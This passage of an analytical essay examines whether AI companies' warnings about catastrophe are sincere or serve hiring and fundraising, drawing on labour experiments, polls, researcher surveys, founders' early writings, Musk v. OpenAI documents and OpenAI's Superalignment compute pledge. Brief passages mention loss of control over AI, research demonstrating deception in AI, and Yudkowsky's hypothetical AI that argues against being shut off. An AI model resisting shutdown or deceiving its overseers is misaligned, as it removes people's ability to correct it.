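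The Elance message was also cheap talk, since the start-up offered no donation, audit or promise that anyone could hold it to.

### More applicants, and better ones

A moral appeal might also change who applies. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List created a data-entry firm and advertised on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They randomly varied the wage they offered more than 1,100 job seekers and whether they mentioned the firm's social responsibility.

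The moral appeal raised the number of applicants by about 25%. Hedblom and colleagues call this comparable to the effect of a 36% pay rise, which slightly overstates it. Raising pay by that much, from $11 to $15 an hour, increased applications by about 32%, so the moral appeal had roughly three quarters of the effect. If applications rise steadily with pay, the appeal had the same effect as a raise of about $3 an hour.

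The people it attracted were also more productive and more accurate. The researchers used a statistical model of the workers' behaviour to estimate that each unit of output from these recruits cost about 25% less. They calculate that a firm spending $1 million a year on social responsibility would recover the money from better recruits alone once it employed 411 people. They also found that high pay and a social purpose reinforced each other, which may be relevant to the leading AI companies, since they offer both.

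So these experiments support the critics' premise that a reputation for good intentions is valuable, even to a firm that wants nothing but profit.

### Why it works, and when it stops working

People may accept less money from a responsible employer because they want to do good, or because they expect it to treat them well. Burbano surveyed the Mechanical Turk workers who had read about the donations and found more support for the second explanation. Workers who took the donations as a sign that the company would treat its workers well wanted about 4 cents less than those who didn't. Those who said the donations made them feel good did not clearly ask for less than the others. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a safety mission could attract recruits who have no interest in safety and want an employer that will treat them well.

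The workers' inference may not be sound. *Corporate Social Responsibility as a Signal in the Labor Market* (Dadon, Villeval and Zultan, 2024) reports a laboratory game in which employers could give to charity before making a wage offer. In one version, each worker then had a 25% chance of losing everything they had earned in that round, and the employer could pay a small sum to make up the loss. Employers who had donated were no more likely to help, and workers were no more likely to accept their offers. The researchers noticed that donating went with helping among male employers, while female donors helped less. They found this only after their main prediction had failed, so it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

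Moral appeals can also become less effective when they look calculated. Dadon and colleagues describe an experiment by Cassar and Meier in which workers produced less if they thought their employer was giving to charity to motivate them. If AI researchers react the same way, a company accused of faking its concern has a commercial reason to fight the accusation, whether or not it is true.

### Moral licence

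Other experiments bear on the accusation that worry about AI gives founders and staff a moral licence. Psychologists call it self-licensing when people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse afterwards.

For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017), List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 workers through Mechanical Turk and told some of them that the employer gave to charity. This led 20% more workers to shirk their main task. The 2021 version reports on more than 1,500 workers and puts the increase at 24%. List and Momeni think that working for a generous employer felt like a good deed, and that some workers then allowed themselves to cheat.

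Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite. They paid people on the same site to make five market-research calls and report what happened. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Workers who had read about the employer's good works misreported 0.65 fewer calls on average, about the same reduction as signing an honour code produced. The message did not change how often they claimed unearned bonuses.

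The wording may explain the conflict. According to Burbano and Chiles, List and Momeni's 2017 result was statistically significant only when the employer said it was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Without that phrase, workers had less reason to feel the good deed was theirs. AI companies with a safety mission resemble the version with the phrase, because they tell staff that their own work helps protect humanity. But in a survey that Burbano and Chiles ran alongside their experiment, people who felt they were personally doing good were less likely to say they would lie to their employer.

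Moral licence is plausible, but the evidence for it in workplaces is mixed. Cheating on a few minutes of dull work is also very different from deciding to release a dangerous model. The critics claim that people do harm because they believe the mission justifies it, and neither experiment tested that.

### From data entry to AI research

These results come from people earning very little. Mechanical Turk workers made an average of $4.80 an hour at the time, and the best-paid workers in the Craigslist experiment made $15. Some AI researchers earn millions a year, so the percentages found for these workers are not a sound guide to what researchers would give up. A 44% cut is $57 for a worker paid $131 and $440,000 for a researcher paid $1 million.

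It is unclear whether a mission would matter more or less to AI researchers than it did to people typing data into spreadsheets. An extra dollar matters less to rich people, so they may be more willing to give up pay for work they believe in. The best workers in Burbano's study responded most to the message, and Burbano cites earlier studies in which scientists took lower pay for the freedom to do and publish research, with the more qualified willing to give up more. This suggests that a mission could matter more to AI researchers.

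The workers in the experiments knew almost nothing about the employer except what it had just told them, whereas an AI researcher can read a company's policies, talk to former employees and compare several offers. The experiments also compared a moral message with no message at all, so they are a poor guide to a market where rival employers make similar claims.

### Investors

Some investors will also give up money for a good cause, or at least say they will when their answer has consequences. In *Get Real!*, Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021) worked with a Dutch pension fund that gave its members a real vote on whether to press companies harder on social and environmental goals. About two thirds were in favour, and support was strong even among members who expected this to lower returns.

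Such investors do not seem to look closely at how much good their money does. *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, a 2023 experiment by Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, found that investors were willing to pay substantially more for a sustainable investment, but not significantly more for one with a larger benefit. This was true even of specialists in social impact investing. If AI investors are similar, a company could gain almost as much from a modest safety programme as from an excellent one, which would make safetywashing tempting. But pension savers and private investors are a poor guide to the venture funds and technology companies that finance AI, which are mostly accountable to other people for their returns.

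### Do warnings distract, and do they sell?

Unusually for this debate, researchers have directly tested the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five news items about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

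The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. Capability is rated on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other ratings use a scale from 1 to 10. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
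| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take catastrophe a little more seriously and did not consistently make them take present harms less seriously. Only one result favours the critics, a fall of 0.42 in the second study that narrowly missed significance and did not appear again in the third and largest study. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

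This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about extinction makes people worry less about discrimination or fraud. It is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril, who is mainly concerned with lawmakers. A parliament has limited time, and a minister who has spent the year on extinction may have none left for chatbots that give bad advice, however worried voters are about both. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of coverage.

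Critics who call the warnings hype also claim that people will think an AI product more powerful, or pay more for it, if its maker calls it dangerous. This claim is central to the argument that fear is used to sell AI, and it seems to be untested. Hoes and Gilardi come closest to testing it. Their extinction headlines raised people's estimates of the damage AI could do, but that doesn't mean anyone would pay more for a chatbot. They also asked participants in their second study how powerful they thought AI was, but their article, which is about distraction, doesn't report how the headlines affected those answers.

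A proper test would offer business customers or investors the same product with and without its maker's warnings, and compare their bids. Serazio's argument implies that the warnings would raise bids, but they might lower them instead, as a warning about a car's brakes presumably would.

Extinction may not be the best subject to rouse the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would mobilise people over AI and tested some on 1,063 respondents. They conclude that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health than to extinction, partly because most people avoid thinking about their own deaths. That counts against the theory that executives talk about extinction for its effect on the public, though they could do so for its effect on investors or recruits.

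### The public believes the warning and distrusts the messenger

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll reported by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interprets a Politico poll from the same month as a sign that most people accept what AI leaders have been telling them.

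People do not seem to like AI leaders any better for warning about its risks. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the heads of AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found the same split for Elon Musk. Many respondents found his quoted warning that AI is an existential risk persuasive, but a majority did not trust him to manage the danger.

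CBS News asked Americans why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier, so many people must believe the motives are mixed. The question was about promoting AI, not warning against it.

This distrust could seriously harm the industry. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 47% wanted the companies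 to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

People disagree about whether the warnings have made the public hostile to AI. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that a company which keeps talking about safety makes people think of danger. Airlines learned this early, and by the 1930s their advertisements avoided mountains, night flights and anything else that might remind people of crashes. Amodei denies that warnings from him or other chief executives caused the hostility. He thinks the public has turned against AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised.

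Amodei has an obvious interest in that answer, but the timing partly supports it. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. Executives had been warning about extinction throughout that time, so the warnings alone cannot explain the change. The warnings may have become more frightening as AI became more capable, and job losses probably matter too, but the polls cannot separate these causes.

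If warnings do turn the public against AI, that doesn't show that the executives who gave them were sincere. The harm is spread across the whole industry, including companies that say nothing, while the company giving the warning may keep most of the benefit. Amodei has said that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers, according to Gioino. Such a company could gain overall even if its warnings made AI less popular. Public fear also makes strict laws more likely, which hurts only companies that don't want them.

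## Statements made with little to gain: early writings, private papers and independent experts

The experiments suggest that employers can profit from a moral message even when nobody can check it, so AI companies' current public statements about their motives are poor evidence. Outsiders can learn more from experts who have nothing to sell, from what founders said before starting their companies, and from founders' private writings.

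In his October 2026 essay, Alexander cites independent experts and the founders' own early warnings to argue that the companies did not invent the fear of AI to make money. Alexander is not neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. But most of his evidence is public, so others can check it.

### Experts outside the companies

Alexander's broadest evidence is a survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from 2024. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72%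 wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

The answers depend partly on how the researchers worded the question. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, they used three versions and gave each participant only one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) prints the wording. Every version began "What probability do you put on" and contained the phrase about extinction or disempowerment, but they differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the typical answers.

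| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% |
| "future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 5% |

People asked about extinction from loss of control of AI gave a figure twice as high as people asked about extinction from AI of any kind, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but many respondents evidently had no firm number in mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 16.2% to the question about AI advances with no time limit, so a minority must have given very high figures.

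Only about 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried may not have opened the survey, but granted that the organisers had tried to guard against this. If half of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, and none of those who didn't answer did, the true share among everyone invited would be 7.5%. That assumption about non-respondents is extreme, but self-selection can have large effects. When researchers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard a very similar question, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure from the 2023 survey.

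The worry predates the commercial boom, so the boom cannot have created it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the median respondent to the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance to an outcome that was "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". OpenAI was only months old at the time, and Anthropic did not exist. The median answer to the same question was still 5% in 2023, when the commercial stakes were much larger. But the share of respondents who wanted more work on reducing the risks rose from 48% in 2016 to 72% in 2024.

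Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had polled experts even earlier, in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that the experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at 31%. Some respondents came from conferences on human-level AI, which attract people who already take the idea seriously.

A larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It collected answers from 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. More people named misinformation (9%), jobs (7%) or hype (5%), and another 4% named the problem of aligning and controlling AI. 87% thought AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks. The response rate was even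 lower in this survey, at about 4%.

Both surveys can be right. A researcher may see a 10% chance that AI ends in disaster and still worry most about the misinformation people meet every day. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. But asking researchers only for their biggest worry misses a danger that many of them rank second.

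*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose three concerns, though only for the years up to 2030. Just 27% chose the most popular concern, weapons and cyberattacks. So Alexander is right that many independent researchers take extinction seriously, but most of them do not treat it as the main problem with AI. This partly supports critics like Khlaaf, who object to the companies' priorities.

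Opinion may also have changed since 2024. Alexander expects a new survey would find more concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

Alexander goes further and claims that independent experts are just as concerned as those in the companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could speed up its own development explosively, which is a small piece of evidence against Alexander's claim. Even so, 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Money might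 explain the gap between the two groups, but company researchers also see more advanced systems than academics do, and people who expect explosive progress have more reason to join a leading company.

A similar selection effect applies to the choice of experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had encountered few of the basic ideas in AI safety. The people who know those ideas best often entered the field because the ideas frightened them. Their fear is very likely sincere, but the fact that nearly everyone in AI safety is afraid is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

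The best-known independent experts did not enter AI for that reason. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. That year Bengio, a professor in Montreal, gave a 20% probability of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this alongside a similar estimate from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%.

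Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This slightly overstates Hinton's independence, since he had worked at Google for about a decade. But both men warned that their own life's work might be a disaster, and neither had a product that the warning could help sell. LeCun, who spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own AI company, says he isn't worried. These cases count against the idea that people profit by expressing alarm, although three people are too few to generalize from.

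Independent experts also tend to become less independent over time. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI and depends on donors who share his concern. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of AI at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Both once worked on safety at OpenAI and have made their careers in the field. They have no AI product to sell, but people in their position gain funding and attention when more people are afraid. An observer who discounts an executive's warning because the executive stands to gain from it should discount theirs too, though probably by less.

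### What the founders said before they had companies

In October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI safe. The other participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript. Alexander presents it as proof that Amodei was discussing the danger from AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and while he had no job in the technology industry.

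It does prove that, but Amodei spent much of the day arguing the sceptical side. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, and then covers the world in tiny smiling faces. Amodei thought such a machine would be "very strangely written", and he and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would misunderstand the world too badly to be a threat, and that systems that worked at all might also tend to be safe. He expected that good design could greatly reduce the risk of an AI manipulating its users.

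Amodei still agreed that, in principle, an AI could be highly capable and want nothing of any value to people. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI predicting that the Earth would be destroyed if anyone turned it off, Amodei replied that "no matter what, we should still shut it off". He thought they disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to make an AI's reasoning transparent and how much effort its builders would put into that.

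So Alexander exaggerates when he writes that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Amodei was much less alarmed in 2013 than he was later, when he put the chance of catastrophe at up to 25%. In one way, this makes the transcript better evidence, because someone who was only performing fear for a worried audience is unlikely to have spent hours disputing the details. But his alarm grew over the same years as his financial stake in AI. AI also became far more capable in those years, which would have alarmed a sincere person, and we can't tell from the transcript how much each contributed.

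The conversation was not strictly private either. The participants edited the text for clarity and privacy, and MIRI published its summary of the disagreements only once they were all happy with it. Still, nobody there had an AI product to promote, and Amodei gained little by taking part.

By July 2017 Amodei was working at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety. In his account of the interview, Alexander stresses Amodei's fear of an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to get ahead. Amodei hoped that the organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate. He had no company of his own, but the interview could help him recruit, because he was building a team and 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good.

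Shane Legg voiced concern even earlier, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 interview for the forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind existed by then, but it was secretive and had nothing to sell to the public. However, one of its early investors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, cared a great deal about AI risk, so Legg's views may already have been useful to the company.

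Sam Altman's early statements came much closer to the founding of his AI company. He was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, when he published a blog post about superhuman AI in February 2015. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that such an AI probably "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. In a follow-up, he called for governments to regulate the technology. By May he was writing to Elon Musk about starting an AI laboratory.

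Musk was by then famous for his fear of AI, and rich enough to pay for the laboratory. His lawsuit alleges that Altman courted him by playing on that fear. Altman may have been sincere in the posts, and nobody has shown that he wrote them with Musk's money in mind. But within months he had a possible reward in view.

Made-up numbers show how much a writer's incentives could matter. Suppose 40% of future founders who sincerely feared AI would have written about the danger beforehand, but only 5% of those who did not fear it. An observer who began at even odds should then be about 89% confident that a founder who had written about it was sincere. Now suppose a billionaire is known to be looking for people who share his fears, and 20% of the insincere would write something to please him. The observer's confidence should then reach only about 67%. Legg's thesis is closer to the first case, and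 Altman's posts to the second.

Old dismissals deserve the same credit as old warnings. Mark Zuckerberg dismissed fears of an AI takeover in 2016, years before Meta was spending heavily to compete with ChatGPT. He already had a commercial interest, because Meta used AI in its products, but his later reassurances seem to reflect a long-held belief.

### Private papers from *Musk v. OpenAI*

Executives who talk about catastrophe only to sell AI should sound calmer in private than in public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers instead tone down their language for the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim, but Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit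 mission, made many private messages public.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit that would own the technology on the world's behalf and support regulation, with "startup-like compensation" for staff if the project succeeded. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The concern in these emails matches his public statements, but he was writing to a billionaire who was worried about AI and whose support he wanted, so the emails are not much better evidence of his beliefs than the blog posts.

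The messages reveal more about how the founders planned to use their ideals. While they were drafting the public announcement in December 2015, Musk wrote that the whole point of it was "to attract top talent". In his own draft, he admitted that the pay would be low by industry standards and hoped that the best researchers would care more about the goal. Musk had been warning about AI for some time, and there is no good reason to think he had stopped believing in the danger when he wrote this. He believed in the mission and also expected it to attract staff who could earn more elsewhere.

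Musk forwarded an article by Alexander arguing that it could be dangerous for OpenAI to publish all its work, because someone unscrupulous might use it to build an unsafe AI first. Ilya Sutskever replied in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

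This email supports both sides of the dispute. Writing to colleagues, with no reason to think outsiders would read the message, Sutskever discussed the danger seriously and took it as a reason to change what OpenAI did later. But he also treated openness, which OpenAI was advertising as a principle, partly as a way to hire people. He describes using the promise to share for gain, but does not suggest that the fear was invented. OpenAI did eventually become secretive, but secrecy by then had commercial advantages too, so outsiders cannot tell from the change whether safety was the deciding reason.

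Even close colleagues found motives hard to judge. In September 2017, during a struggle over who would control a proposed for-profit company, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. They feared that the structure could let Musk become a dictator with control of the technology. Although they had worked with Altman for almost two years, they also told him that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked whether AI was truly his main motivation.

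At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control such an AI, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2017 email shows that his co-founders shared the worry long before the lawsuit.

Page Hedley's account of a meeting in the same year suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not all care about the same things. Amodei had hired Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He gave executives a presentation on how they might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, that Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we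 raise more money? How do we win?"

Hedley was recalling the conversation almost nine years later and had by then organised a public campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so the wording may not be exact. Brockman may also have thought that OpenAI could not make AI safe unless it won. But if the account is broadly right, it is a mistake to ask whether OpenAI as a whole was sincere, because one senior employee had hired an adviser to find a way out of the race while a co-founder wanted to know how the advice would help OpenAI win it. According to Alexander, Brockman usually got his way in such disputes.

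Brockman's journal is probably the most private of these documents, since he apparently wrote it only for himself. In November 2017 he considered telling Musk that OpenAI was committed to remaining a nonprofit, and wrote that if it became a benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls the entry the most damaging evidence against OpenAI, and notes that the judge cited it in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. Elsewhere in the journal Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars, and he later told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

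The journal is strong evidence that Brockman was thinking about money and had doubts about how honest OpenAI was being with Musk. It is much weaker evidence about whether he believed AI was dangerous, because those entries are about ownership and control. A person who wants to be a billionaire and misleads a business partner may still fear AI.

The trial did not settle what the papers prove about OpenAI's mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, stresses that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, so neither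 side can cite the verdict as a finding on whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

The papers are also a selection. OpenAI released Sutskever's email in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to less openness, while Musk's lawyers used the journal to show that OpenAI's leaders had deceived him. Each side left documents that hurt its own case for the other to find. Outsiders have seen only a small part of what the founders wrote, so they cannot tell how often the founders discussed catastrophe when nobody was trying to raise money or win an argument.

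Musk's lawyers could demand OpenAI's internal documents, and would have welcomed an executive's admission that the talk of danger was a sales pitch. No such admission became public, and the most damaging material that did concerned money, control and the promise to stay a nonprofit. This is only modest evidence that the fear was real, because the lawsuit was about a charity's money and the lawyers may not have looked very hard for doubts about the risk itself. No comparable lawsuit has opened up the early papers of Anthropic or DeepMind, so the lack of embarrassing journals from their founders is not evidence of sincerity.

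### Sincerity without a plot

Alexander's claim that a corporate plot would be very stupid is less persuasive than his evidence about experts and founders. It gives some reason to doubt that the whole industry agreed to frighten people, but less reason to doubt that a single company tried to, since one company may gain from warnings that hurt the industry as a whole. Companies also make stupid decisions fairly often, so the stupidity of a plot is only limited evidence that it didn't happen.

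More importantly, concern about AI can help a business without anyone having planned it. A founder who has always feared AI might mention it in a speech, notice that good researchers apply for jobs the next week, and mention it more often. He would still believe everything he said, but the business would affect which of his beliefs he repeated, and to whom. Kayser-Bril, who thinks opportunism is likelier than a conspiracy, could accept nearly all of Alexander's evidence and keep most of his own argument. Alexander has a good answer to people who think the companies made up the danger, but emails from 2015 and 2016 show that the founders were thinking about recruitment and the danger at the same time.

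Early belief is also a poor guide to what a founder does later. Amodei worried about an arms race in 2017 and started another competitor four years later, which may have betrayed that worry or been his best attempt to act on it. Musk warned about AI before such warnings were common and gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. OpenAI's lawyers argued that by 2017 he wanted a for-profit company, provided he controlled it, and that he sued only after starting a rival. Even if they were wrong about his motives for suing, his fear of AI in 2015 is almost no evidence of how carefully xAI builds it now.

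## Hiring, pay and resignations

Musk and Sutskever expected OpenAI's ideals to help it hire people, and the experiments with data-entry workers suggest that such appeals work. A developer that says it fears catastrophe can attract researchers who share the fear and want to act on it. Some will accept less money than they could earn elsewhere. These researchers also have a reason to stay that a richer rival can't match with higher pay alone.

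Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, judged that a good reputation for safety probably helps AI companies attract the best staff, though they inferred this from incentives and did not measure hiring. They also sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published since 2022. About 39% were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Only one was an attempt to demonstrate deception or similar misbehaviour in an AI. So a researcher who joins to prevent a catastrophe may end up doing work that the company wanted for its products anyway.

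### Hiring people who are already worried

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) combines a warning about AI catastrophe with a job advertisement. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that it had no way to control such a system. It then announced a team to solve the problem, promised it a fifth of the company's computing power and invited people to apply. It told successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!"

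Any advertisement for that job would have had to describe the danger, so the page is poor evidence of whether OpenAI was using the fear or acting on it, though it was probably doing both.

Anthropic has hired from organisations that fund work on AI risk. Joe Carlsmith describes one such move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). At Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, he had led research into how dangerous advanced AI might be. He left to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. Such hires can influence a company from inside, but each also leaves one fewer independent expert outside. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

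Even people who care about safety can be drawn to an AI lab by something other than fear. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls hesitating in 2022 between Anthropic and a short contract at OpenAI. A co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder's advice. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join. By his account, written from memory four years later, the prospect of being close to people with influence won him over.

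Anthropic tries to screen out people who only want money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that every candidate has a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. The answers are weak evidence of sincerity, since anyone who wants the shares can guess what the interviewer hopes to hear and say it.

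A company could better identify researchers who are worried about AI catastrophe by paying less. Suppose researchers could earn $1 million elsewhere, and the worried ones would accept $700,000 to work on safety. An offer of $800,000 would attract only the worried researchers, but $1.2 million would attract the others too, so accepting the job would no longer be evidence of concern. Amodei has reportedly begun to doubt whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, and The Next Web points out that his company pays the highest salaries in AI.

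Hiring only sincere people is weak evidence that a company's leaders are sincere themselves. A cynical founder would also be glad to have talented researchers who worked hard for a cause. But hiring them would be a risk, because they would notice if the safety work was a sham, and some might leave and say so.

### The Superalignment promise

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of a safety promise that helped with recruitment, though the team lasted less than a year and most of its leading figures have since left the company. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, had four years to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. They planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power, so the computing power they were promised was essential. Leike publicised the promise himself,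 writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023).

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. All six said the team had never received anything close to 20%. The team's share of OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets was far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

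Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to fight for its budget. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise and stopped honouring it after the quarrel, but a shortage from the start would make it harder to believe that they ever intended to keep it.

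According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team's actual share was about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

It is hard to say what would have counted as keeping the promise. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether this meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, the share that the *New Yorker* reported would have been on schedule. The pledge also covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. OpenAI and Altman later said that they were keeping the commitment and that it applied to safety work across the company. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say that many teams would contribute,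 but it introduced the 20% as part of launching this team.

The promise did little to constrain OpenAI, because outsiders could not see the budget and insiders had no agreed way to measure it. Researchers who joined because of the promise were committing years of their careers to something OpenAI could abandon with few consequences.

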